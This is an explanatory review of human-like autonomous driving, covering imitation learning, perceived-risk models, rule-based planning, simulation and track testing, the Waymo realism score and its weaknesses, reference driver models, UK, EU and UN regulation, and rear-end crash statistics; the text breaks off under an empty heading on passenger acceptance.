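# Human-like autonomous driving: imitating drivers, modelling perceived risk, and writing rules

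## How an automated car decides what to do, and how it is tested

Human-like autonomous driving is the attempt to build automated cars that drive the way people do. An automated car's hardware and software do all the driving, at least in certain places and conditions. These cars now share public roads with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who have to anticipate what the cars will do. Engineers have tried three main ways to make a car drive like a person: copying recorded human driving, modelling the risk a driver feels, and writing rules in advance.

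The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines the "dynamic driving task" as everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle, excluding choosing a destination or scheduling a trip. It divides this task into tactical functions, which take seconds (picking a lane, accepting a gap, overtaking), and operational functions, which take milliseconds (small steering inputs to stay in lane, braking for a sudden hazard). An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), dropped the time scales and classed perception, planning and the choice of manoeuvre as tactical. Imitating drivers, modelling perceived risk and writing rules differ mostly in how they handle the tactical functions.

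### From sensors to steering

A car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) on a two-way street. A van is parked half in the car's lane, 40 m ahead, so the car must cross the centre line to pass it. Another car, 90 m away, is coming the other way, also at 10 m/s. The gap between the two cars shrinks by 20 m every second, so if neither changes speed, they will meet in 4.5 s, 45 m up the road, beside the van.

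Perception is the software that turns camera images, radar returns and laser reflections (lidar) into a description of the scene. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic, is a good example of such a description. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) sets out its format. Each road user is a box with a centre point, length, width, height, heading and velocity, updated ten times a second, and a flag marks the moments when it was out of range or hidden. Around the boxes is a map of lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps, with the state of any traffic lights. On the street with the van, perception outputs one box with zero velocity, one box moving towards the car at 10 m/s, and a centre line, but not the oncoming driver's intentions.

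The planner chooses the car's path and speed from sensor data. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide this job into route planning, behaviour planning and trajectory planning. Route planning chooses the roads to take and hardly matters here. Behaviour planning chooses the manoeuvre, which in this case means waiting for the other car or going first. Trajectory planning produces a list of positions with a time for each, usually covering the next few seconds.

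Both options leave a fairly small margin. If the car slows to an average of 6 m/s, it reaches the van after 6.7 s, about a second after the oncoming car has passed. To get past the van first, it would have to accelerate to more than 50 km/h, and it would be pulling back into its lane just as the other car arrived. A human driver could also edge out a little and watch whether the other driver yields. Hu and colleagues describe human drivers doing much the same when they cut into a lane, and judge that automated cars still lack an understanding of how others will react to such a move.

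In the standard formulation, trajectory planning is an optimisation problem. The planner looks for the sequence of controls that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} J_k(x_k, u_k) + J_K(x_K)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the car at step $k$ (its position, heading and speed), $u_k$ is the acceleration and steering at that step, and $J$ is a cost that rises with whatever the designers want to avoid, such as delay or harsh braking. The solution must obey the vehicle's physics, keep states and controls within their upper and lower limits, and stay in free space, the states in which the car hits nothing. Because the oncoming car is moving, the planner needs a prediction of its position at each step. Whether the result is human-like depends on the cost and the prediction.

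Control carries out the plan by converting the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands and correcting small departures from the path. Meanwhile, perception updates its description of the surroundings and the planner makes a new plan, so the car usually follows only the first part of each plan.

A policy is a function that maps what the car observes to what it does. It can be a neural network with millions of learned parameters or a page of hand-written conditions.

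### Three ways to deal with the van

A planner that copies people needs recordings of drivers in similar situations. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest method, behaviour cloning, as ordinary supervised learning. A network is trained on many pairs of a situation and the action a person took in it, and learns to predict the action from the situation. If most drivers in the recordings waited when an oncoming car was at a similar distance, the network will output "wait", although no line of the program states who should go first.

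A risk model is based on the observation that a driver may have no rule in mind and simply slow down until the gap stops feeling uncomfortable. The Driver's Risk Field, which Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink published in 2020, spreads a two-dimensional field over the road ahead of the car, and perceived risk rises where that field overlaps with things that would be harmful to hit. If going round the van at 10 m/s would push the risk over a set limit, the car slows down or takes a wider path, and it can use any combination of speed and path that keeps the risk under the limit.

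Under Rule 163 of the British Highway Code (*Using the road*), a driver on this street should give way to oncoming traffic before passing a vehicle parked on the driver's own side. A programmer still has to specify how near an oncoming car must be for the automated car to give way, where to stop, and what to do if the oncoming driver also stops and waves the car through. The Code leaves that last case to judgement. Its rules advise drivers when to give way but never give anyone the right of way (*General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*).

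### One network from camera to steering

The systems described so far use separate modules for perception, planning and control. An end-to-end system instead uses one learned model to turn sensor data into steering commands, or at least a trajectory. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s that mapped images of the road to steering commands, and to PilotNet, a later network that learned from human demonstrations and steered a car on real roads. Networks of this kind lacked information about the route, and the same camera view can call for different actions depending on whether the car should turn left or go straight on. Conditional imitation learning solved this by giving the network a navigation command along with the image.

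A single model is attractive because all its parts serve the driving. When modules are built separately, the perception module can score well on detection but be of little help to the planner, because finding a car in a driveway counts as much towards the score as finding the van. Current end-to-end systems still keep a good deal of internal structure. UniAD, which Guan and colleagues treat as a turning point, detects and tracks objects, maps the road and predicts movements, but its designers organised these tasks around the final plan.

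The term "end-to-end" describes how the software is arranged and does not specify the source of the car's behaviour. Most end-to-end networks learn mainly by imitation, so they belong with the copying approach. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and reward, has played a smaller part. Hu and colleagues say that deployed cars often use learned methods only to choose the manoeuvre and keep conventional methods underneath as a safeguard, because engineers find it hard to verify what a large network will do in unusual cases.

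### Gaps measured in seconds

Time headway and time to collision are two common measures of how close is too close. Time headway is the distance to the vehicle in front divided by the following car's speed. The European Commission defines time to collision as the time left before two road users collide if neither changes speed, taking their paths into account. For one vehicle behind another, it equals the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds.

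Suppose the car has passed the van and is now 30 m behind a lorry. The car is travelling at 15 m/s and the lorry at 10 m/s. The headway is 30 / 15 = 2 s. The car is closing at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 30 / 5 = 6 s.

Headway doesn't measure how fast a gap is closing, and time to collision doesn't reveal tailgating at a steady speed. If the lorry speeds up to 15 m/s, the gap stops shrinking and there is no finite time to collision, but the headway is still 2 s. With only 5 m between them, there would still be no finite time to collision, even though the headway would be a third of a second.

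### Recorded traffic

Testers work with scenarios, which the regulation defines as sequences or combinations of situations used to assess an automated system's safety. Under the regulation, nominal scenarios are foreseeable and uncritical, critical scenarios involve rare or unexpected conditions, and failure scenarios involve the failure of a component. Meeting an oncoming car beside a parked van is nominal, but low sun glaring into the cameras would bring it closer to critical.

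Many scenarios come from recordings, and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset is among the most widely used sources. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, released it in 2021. It contains over 100,000 scenes of 20 s each, more than 570 hours in all, recorded on over 1,750 km of roadway in six US cities. The scenes are crowded, with more than 32 road users in 46% of them, at least one pedestrian in 57% and at least one cyclist in 16%. For most purposes researchers use shorter clips of 9.1 s, or 91 time steps. *RetroMotion* (2025), a paper on predicting movement, divides these clips in the usual way, taking one second of past movement and the map as input and predicting up to eight seconds of future movement.

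The collection differs from what a car encounters on the road in two ways that matter for training or testing a planner. Ettinger and colleagues chose its scenes by searching a much larger store of data for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, close passes, hard accelerations and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, because vehicles in ordinary traffic mostly go straight at a constant speed. The tracks are also cleaner than those a car has while driving, because Waymo produced them afterwards with models too large for a car to run in real time, and those models could use later frames to correct earlier ones.

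### Kinds of test

An open-loop test requires the fewest resources. The planner receives a recording of the drive so far and outputs a trajectory. A program then measures how far that trajectory is from the one the human driver took, commonly as the average distance between the two over all time steps. The planner's output does not affect what happens next in the test. Guan and colleagues point out that a planner therefore scores badly if it finds an equally safe way past the van when the human driver waited behind it. They also point out that a planner that drifts a little towards the van at every step never has to recover, because the test puts it back where the human was at each new step.

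In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what it meets next. A simulator moves the car along the planned path and works out what the sensors would now pick up, then the planner produces a new plan and the cycle repeats. According to Rahmani and colleagues, the nuPlan benchmark gives the resulting drive a combined score for progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and time to collision. The score drops to zero if the car hits something, leaves the road or fails to make progress.

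A planner can improve on one kind of test and get worse on the other. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reports on Qwen-Drive, a planner trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised its open-loop score slightly, but in closed-loop simulation with traffic that reacted to it, its score fell from 0.766 to 0.408 and collisions rose from 13 to 57.

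Testers also have to decide how the other road users in a simulation move. Under log replay, these road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. *DriveE2E* (2025), a log-replay benchmark, combines replayed traffic with simulated sensor input for the tested car, on the grounds that recorded trajectories are realistic and every run is repeatable. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) adds that if a model also controlled the surrounding traffic, that model might cause a bad result. But log replay can cause collisions. On the street with the van, if the recorded driver went straight through and the tested car stops to give way, a vehicle that was following the recorded driver will run into the back of it.

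Testers therefore separate at-fault collisions, which the tested car caused, from the rest. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat a collision as the tested car's fault unless the car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. They found that replay inflates the total number of collisions but misses some that the tested car causes.

Simulated traffic can instead react to the tested car. In AETHER, each vehicle keeps to its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces such formulas with agents that learned from data, to make the traffic's behaviour more varied and more human-like. An oncoming car can then slow down when the tested car edges out, but how closely its response matches a real driver's depends on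 the quality of the model.

A human-in-the-loop driving simulator puts a person in a seat with a steering wheel, pedals and screens. In some experiments the person drives while researchers record how they handle the van. In others the person rides along while a policy drives and then rates how it felt, or drives the oncoming car. The reactions are real and nobody can get hurt, but each session takes up a volunteer's time.

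Track tests put a real car through scripted events. The 2026 amendment to the EU rules includes several such tests for automated parking. In one, testers place an object close to the stationary vehicle, which must not set off, and then remove the object. In another, the tested vehicle and a second vehicle reach a junction at about the same time, and the tested vehicle must respect the right of way.

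Tests on public roads expose an automated car to situations that test designers did not anticipate. However, Li and colleagues note that these trials are expensive, possibly dangerous and hard to scale up. Testers also cannot reproduce the same encounter with an oncoming car. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that their systems are safe and obey traffic rules. The systems must drive at least as well as a competent person, and manufacturers must keep monitoring their cars and reporting how they perform once they are on the road.

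## What "human-like" driving means and how it is measured

The UN rules compare an automated car with a competent person. Researchers who call a planner human-like usually mean something else, such as that it matches one recorded drive, shares the habits of drivers in general or seems human to a passenger. *Human-like Driving*, a survey by Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), describes the aim as behaving like real drivers, which could mean any of these.

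These comparisons can give opposite answers about the same driving. For example, a driver comes to a junction with a stop sign, sees nobody, slows to 2 m/s (about 7 km/h) and rolls through. The driver has broken the law but hasn't endangered anyone. Whether an automated car at the same junction would be more human-like if it rolled through or stopped fully depends on the comparison.

### Matching one recorded drive

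The most literal measure, used in open-loop tests, is the average displacement error, which is the average distance between the planner's trajectory and the recorded one. If the recorded driver rolled through a stop sign and the car stops, the car loses perhaps 2 s. Once both are back at 10 m/s, it is 20 m behind and stays there for the rest of the clip. That gap is much larger than the average error of 7.9 m over eight seconds that *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports for simulated road users that simply kept their last speed and heading.

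If the recorded driver had stopped, the car that rolled through would have had the large error instead, so the result depends on which driver happened to be recorded.

Montali and colleagues consider the measure a poor guide to realism for this reason. A common fix is to let a model produce several trajectories and score only the closest one. A model that rolls in some trajectories and stops in others then scores well whether the recorded driver rolled or stopped, but it would score just as well if all its other trajectories ran off the road. The ranking of models also depends on the measure. In the 2023 results, MVTA had nearly twice the average error of MTR+++ (3.9 m against 2.1 m), yet it ranked higher on the statistical score that Montali and colleagues preferred.

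### Blending in

*How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* (Cornelisse, 2025) calls a policy human-like if it blends in, meaning it behaves in a way that is statistically consistent with human drivers. At a stop sign, this depends on how many drivers roll through and at what speeds, not on any one driver's choice. If most drivers roll through, a car that does the same blends in.

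Human-like driving is different from driving like the average person. If half of all drivers stop and the other half cross the line at 2 m/s, the average speed at the line is 1 m/s, a speed nobody chose. In *HAD-Gen*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) warn that a model that infers one set of goals from all drivers tends to produce this kind of average. They first sort recorded drivers into aggressive, normal and cautious groups by how much of each drive was at high, medium or low risk, judging risk from time headway and the inverse of time to collision. They then train a separate policy for each group, so testers can simulate traffic with any mix of the three.

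### How the Waymo realism score works

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a widely used test of blending in. Waymo set it up in 2023 for "sim agents", the simulated road users that surround a tested car. Montali and colleagues wanted agents that behave somewhere between replayed traffic, which looks too aggressive because it never gives way, and traffic that follows simple formulas, which gives way too readily. Researchers now also use the challenge's score to judge driving policies.

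The scoring has five steps:

1. From the usual one second of recorded movement, the model under test simulates the next eight seconds for every road user in the scene, up to 128 of them. It does this 32 times from the same start, and each of these runs is a rollout.
2. A scoring program extracts nine features of each road user's behaviour. Four describe its motion (speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration). Three concern other road users (distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether it collided), and two concern the map (distance to the road edge, and whether it left the road). Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists a tenth that arrived in 2025, whether a vehicle ran a red light.
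3. For each road user and each feature, the program pools the values from all 32 rollouts and all 80 time steps, 2,560 values in total. It sorts them into the bins of a histogram and turns the counts into probabilities. For collisions and road departures, it uses the share of rollouts in which the event happened at least once.
4. The program looks up what the real road user did. If 10% of the simulated speeds fell in the bin that contains 2 m/s, then each step at which the real driver was doing 2 m/s gets a likelihood of 0.10. The program averages the logarithms of these likelihoods over time and converts the result back to a number that is normally between 0 and 1.
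5. It takes a weighted sum over the features and averages the result over all scenes.

For one road user, steps 4 and 5 come to

$$m_j = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_j(t)\right), \qquad \text{score} = \sum_j w_j\, m_j$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the probability of the recorded value of feature $j$ at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps with valid data, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. If a driver spent half the steps in a speed bin with probability 0.4 and the other half in one with probability 0.1, the likelihood for speed is the square root of 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.2.

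Even a perfect copy of the recorded drive scores less than 1. The driver's speed changes over the eight seconds, so the pooled speeds spread over several bins and no bin has a probability of 1. When Montali and colleagues submitted the recorded drives, repeated 32 times, the drives scored 0.722 overall. They received perfect scores for collisions and road departures but only 0.330 for acceleration.

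Models that produce varied futures score higher. Montali and colleagues found that a model scored 11% better when it sampled 32 different futures than when it repeated its most likely one. At the stop sign, a policy that stops in some rollouts and rolls through in others gives both outcomes some probability, so it never scores very badly.

None of the ten features concerns stop signs. A rolling stop affects the score mainly through speed and acceleration, which count as normal if the recorded drivers also rolled. Because speeds are pooled over time, a car that stops at the line at this junction can have nearly the same speed histogram as one that stops 10 m further on, in the path of crossing traffic.

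### Why removing mistakes lowers the score

Cornelisse tested the score on driving whose quality was already known. She first removed every scene with a collision or an off-road event from the recorded drives. The remaining drives, repeated 32 times, scored 0.820, and a random policy scored 0.454. The usable range is therefore about 0.37, and a difference of 0.03 between two policies is about a twelfth of it.

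Cornelisse's ceiling is higher than the 2023 figure of 0.722 partly because the weights had changed. Montali and colleagues gave collisions and road departures each twice the weight of any other feature, so the two made up about 36% of the score. In the version Cornelisse analysed, each carried 25%, so they made up half the score, while the four motion features together made up 20%.

Because two yes-or-no features carry so much weight, the score can change in unexpected ways. Cornelisse took the recorded drives and added one artificial collision to each of the 32 rollouts, and the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57. When she put a collision at every time step of a single rollout, the score barely changed, because the program only checks whether a rollout contains a collision.

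The recordings also contain false collisions. Cornelisse sampled 5,000 scenes at random and found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and an off-road event in 16.3%. She treats these as labelling errors because the scenes show ordinary driving. For instance, a box drawn slightly too large around a car can overlap the box around its neighbour. Waymo's current scoring code uses rounded capsules instead of boxes because they fit real shapes better.

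In a separate test, also on 5,000 random scenes, Cornelisse compared two imaginary policies. One reproduced the recorded trajectories exactly, and the other did the same but with every collision and off-road event deleted. The error-free policy scored only 0.72, well below the exact copy, and would have come 35th out of 36 on the public leaderboard. (The 0.722 in Waymo's 2023 results is a different measurement.)

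The fourth step of the scoring causes this. Suppose the recording wrongly shows a car leaving the road. A policy that stays on the road in all 32 rollouts gives that event almost zero probability, so it loses nearly all of the 25% of that car's score that depends on road departures. A policy that leaves the road every time gets full marks. The scoring works the same way when the event is real, so a policy also loses points for avoiding a crash that a human driver had.

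For simulated traffic, this is partly intended. Montali and colleagues point out that real traffic includes distracted drivers, and that a simulator without them would make a planner look safer than it is. Cornelisse accepts that Waymo never offered the challenge as a test of cars for the road. Her objection is strongest when researchers use the score for a policy meant to drive a car, which should reproduce neither real human errors nor false ones. She proposes treating collisions and road departures as hard limits and measuring human-likeness separately, with more attention to timing and to how drivers yield and accept gaps.

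Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) already report two numbers in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*: the share of drives that reach their goal and the Waymo score, which still counts collisions. Reporting safety clearly matters because the policy with the highest realism score in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) had a worse collision rate than its competitors.

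### Showing the trends that driver studies find

Psychologists and traffic researchers have found regular patterns in how drivers respond to changes in the road. For example, drivers slow down where the road narrows, and the Driver's Risk Field reproduces this trend among others. A model can count as human-like if its behaviour changes in the same direction as people's and by a similar amount, even if it never matches any driver's exact path.

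Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, tested a model largely in this way. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to keep surprise low. The simulated driver receives only the angle that another vehicle takes up in its view and the rate at which that angle grows, rather than direct measurements of distance and speed. It can't detect growth below a certain threshold. From this it predicts a range of paths for the other vehicle, weighted towards those that obey the rules of the road.

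At each moment the program measures how poorly the current plan meets the driver's preferences, which include keeping up speed, staying in lane, avoiding harsh braking and steering, and above all avoiding collisions. It adds the result to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, the simulated driver drops the plan and chooses another. In one run, the car was travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 s behind a vehicle that suddenly braked. The simulated driver noticed after 0.6 s, and the total reached the threshold 0.6 s later. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other took another 0.2 s, so the response time was 1.4 s.

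Schumann and colleagues ran 896 simulations of this kind with different speeds and gaps. The simulated driver reacted faster when the gap was short and braked harder when a collision was nearer, in line with earlier studies of real drivers. They then tried the model on a junction where another car turns right into the driver's lane without yielding. They had not adjusted it for this situation, but its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 s of those of people in a Canadian driving simulator. The model matched people less closely when an oncoming car drifted partly into the driver's lane, typically steering at least half a second later than they did.

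This kind of test needs data on how drivers behave at many junctions with stop signs, some with a clear view and some with hedges blocking it, some empty and some busy. If people roll through empty junctions and stop at busy ones, a car that does the same has the right trend, and one that always stops is less human-like by this measure because its behaviour doesn't vary. The trend alone isn't enough, though, because a car could slow down in all the right places and still roll through every junction at twice human speed. Partly for this reason, Schumann and colleagues compared actual response times as well as the direction in which they changed.

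### Being taken for a human driver

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a person's. In a driving Turing test, the judges are passengers or onlookers. Passengers take a series of rides without seeing who or what is in control, and after each one they say whether the driver was human. Onlookers can do the same with video clips, or from another car in a simulator. If people drove half the rides, guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and the car passes if the judges do no better than that over a large number of rides. The test needs many rides because someone who was guessing would still get at least 13 out of 20 right about 13% of the time.

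The choice of route can decide the result. Almost any competent planner would pass on a straight, empty road, because a person and a machine drive much the same way there. A few minutes of merging and negotiating narrow streets give the judges far more evidence.

How passengers interpret the car's behaviour at the stop sign depends on what they believe about machines. Someone who expects a computer to obey every sign will take a full stop at an empty junction as a sign of automation, even when a law-abiding person is driving. These beliefs will probably change as more people ride in automated cars, so the same driving could fail the test one year and pass it a few years later. Passengers may also prefer a ride that they correctly identify as automated, so a tester who wants to know about comfort or trust has to ask about those separately.

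### Matching a careful and competent driver

In Britain, "careful and competent" driving is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* extends it to automated cars by requiring ministers to draw up safety principles with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A vehicle must also be able to travel "legally", which the Act defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. These sections were not yet in force in June 2026.

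That month the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out ten draft principles for public comment. It places a careful and competent driver above the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier considered requiring automated cars to match a driver who never causes an accident, or to be safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

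The phrase is still vague, and the department's earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition. Most respondents listed behaviours such as anticipating hazards, driving smoothly and obeying signs. The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because there will be too few automated cars on British roads for some time to produce statistically meaningful figures. For its assessment of lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

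Although the legal standard is vague, it is clear about the stop sign. The first of the draft principles requires automated cars to obey traffic laws and signs. Under the tenth, any human data a company uses for comparison should come from unimpaired, undistracted drivers who follow the rules. Recordings of people rolling through stop signs would not qualify, even if most people did it. A car can therefore drive like the people around it at this junction and still fall short of the legal standard.

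### Reference drivers as safety yardsticks

To use the standard in a simulation, a tester needs a program that represents the careful and competent driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, provides this for a few motorway situations. The tester runs the automated system and a simulated human driver through the same conflict. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the crash was preventable and the automated system should have avoided it too. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) checked the regulation's two simulated drivers against real people.

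Both programs can brake but not steer, and the simpler one works from fixed thresholds. When a vehicle in the next lane moves more than 0.375 m from the centre of that lane, the simulated driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to get ready to brake. It then brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 s, reaching a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m during the reaction time, and the driver still doesn't brake if more than 20 m is left. The other program, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes in proportion to the threat, at up to 4 m/s² while risk is building and up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent.

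Olleja and colleagues took 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers in their daily driving. In each, a slower vehicle had cut in abruptly. They removed the real driver's braking and had each model control the car instead. The threshold model generally braked later than the person had and crashed in three cases. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked much earlier than people did, possibly because it overreacted to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the threshold model falls short of a competent and careful driver and that the Fuzzy Safety Model is overly careful. The threshold model's late braking across many cases is stronger evidence against it than the three crashes, because the set included only cases in which the human driver had avoided a crash.

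Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe one of Waymo's own reference drivers, NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. It reacts as an attentive person would, based on data from human drivers. Waymo's cars have to match or beat it across groups of similar scenarios before they go into driverless service. Kusano and colleagues say that no real driver performs at this level all the time, since everyone looks away from the road now and then. The program also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever turns out best, while a real driver has to choose one without knowing the outcome. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, a NIEON driver responding to the other party's mistake reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

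In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON that came out of the active-inference research with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person would react. ReD also simulates how the driver's expectations change as the situation develops and which manoeuvre the driver picks, so the model no longer relies on hindsight. It runs without human annotation, so it could cover thousands of scenarios. Waymo describes it as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver and has released the research code for non-commercial use.

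It is debatable whether ReD deserves that description. Schumann and colleagues built their model to reproduce what drivers do, including their failures, and the features that make it human-like also make it crash. In one scenario, from a simulator study at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car veers across the road towards the driver. Most of the human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When Schumann and colleagues let it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6%. In the harder version of the junction scenario, they removed the gradual build-up of surprise so that the simulated driver could re-plan at every step, and it avoided every collision.

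That is useful for deciding which crashes an attentive person could have prevented. But with the settings in the 2025 paper, an automated car could crash in four out of five of those head-on encounters and still match the benchmark. Schumann and colleagues fitted the model to drivers in general, not to drivers chosen for their care. Waymo's argument for calling the model careful and competent therefore depends mostly on its constant attention to the road, as was also true of NIEON.

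These reference drivers don't help assess the rolling stop, because testers use them to judge how a car responds to a conflict with another road user, and an empty junction has no other road users.

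## The reasons for making cars drive like people, and the objections

Researchers give four main reasons for making an automated car drive like a person: other road users can predict it, passengers will accept it, it can settle who goes first, and it won't hold up traffic. These reasons support different kinds of human-likeness, and none requires a car to copy everything people do.

### Being predictable to other drivers

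Lu and colleagues argue that other road users find the unfamiliar behaviour of automated cars hard to predict, which could lead to severe conflicts. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Like Decision-Making of Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Traffic Scenarios*, also attribute the demand for human-like driving to safety problems that arise when automated cars drive differently from people.

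The argument for making cars drive like people has three premises. Drivers predict what a car will do by assuming it will behave like the cars they know. Automated cars sometimes behave differently, for example by braking for something a person would ignore. Some of the resulting wrong predictions lead to collisions.

Rear-end crashes are the obvious place to look for evidence, because a following driver has to predict when the car ahead will slow down. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites an analysis of the crash reports that companies testing in California filed between September 2014 and March 2017. In most of those crashes, another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, usually while the automated car was stopped or nearly stopped. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) sorted 322 crashes involving automated cars by what happened just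 beforehand. The largest group, 105 crashes (33%), was rear-end crashes in which the vehicle in front had stopped.

These are shares of all crashes, though, and one type's share can grow because the other types have become rarer. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, instead compared rates per mile, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Other vehicles hit Waymo's driverless cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars in the same areas, and Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often.

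Suppose that, over some distance, human-driven cars hit the vehicle ahead 100 times and other vehicles hit them from behind 100 times. Over the same distance, Waymo's cars would hit the vehicle ahead 9 times and other vehicles would hit them 60 times. Waymo's car would be in front in 60 of its 69 rear-end crashes, or 87%, compared with 50% for human-driven cars. Other vehicles would hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven cars, but someone looking only at Waymo's crash reports would conclude that other drivers keep running into its cars.

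The study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) covered only 64 driverless Waymo crashes of all types, so the exact percentages are uncertain (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). But Jang found a similar imbalance across all US operators. In crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag, automated cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. For human-driven cars, the two numbers were equal.

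The crash data don't show that automated cars have more rear-end crashes than human drivers do, though they are consistent with the weaker claim that more predictable automated cars would have even fewer. By June 2026 Waymo had recorded 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, including those its own cars caused, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from its human benchmark. This was the smallest reduction for any type of injury crash it lists. Some of the gap between this reduction and the others is unavoidable, because a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

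Jang looked for signs that abrupt braking was to blame. Automated cars were stationary at impact in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, so they did not appear more prone to stopping where people wouldn't. This is weak evidence about braking, since a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the car behind hits it.

People who make the prediction argument worry about crashes like one described in a report filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix was queuing at a signalled pedestrian crossing. It moved forward, then stopped again before the crosswalk because the signal was flashing red. The car behind, which had also been standing still, drove into it. The other driver may have expected the Waymo car to keep going, as many people would have. But a flashing red signal requires a stop, and a distracted driver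 could have hit a human-driven car in the same way.

### How drivers treat automated cars

Several studies have found that drivers follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones, whereas they would presumably keep their distance if they couldn't predict them. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes experiments in which people felt more comfortable following an automated Chevrolet Bolt and left shorter headways. Analyses of recorded traffic, including Waymo's, also found shorter headways behind automated cars. Shorter headways give the following driver less time to react, so they could cause rear-end crashes even if the car in front is perfectly predictable.

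In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied cut-ins, in which a driver changes lanes into the space ahead of another car. In 25,906 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, they found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 m ahead of the others. Traffic was faster around the Waymo cars, but the difference was still about 1.7 m among cars moving at 40 to 65 km/h.

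The cut-ins were less dangerous than the distances suggest. In 91% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car, the gap wasn't shrinking when the other vehicle entered the lane. Cut-ins closer than 5 m made up 9% of those ahead of the Waymo car and 14% of those ahead of human drivers.

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Some drivers may deliberately exploit a car they know won't speed up to close the gap. Others may have learned that it brakes smoothly and reliably, and adjusted their idea of a safe gap. Either way, these drivers are predicting the car quite well. They may also have separate expectations for automated cars, since *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites a study in which people responded differently to automated cars only when they could recognise them by sight.

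Driving more like a person does not always make a car more predictable. At an empty junction with a stop sign, a car that rolls through as often as people do matches human behaviour, but the driver behind has to guess whether it will stop. A car that always stops is less human-like but easier to predict, at least for drivers who know what kind of car it is. The argument from predictability supports copying general trends in human driving, such as slowing gradually and at the usual places, but gives no reason to copy the variation between drivers, let alone their mistakes.

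### Being acceptable to passengers

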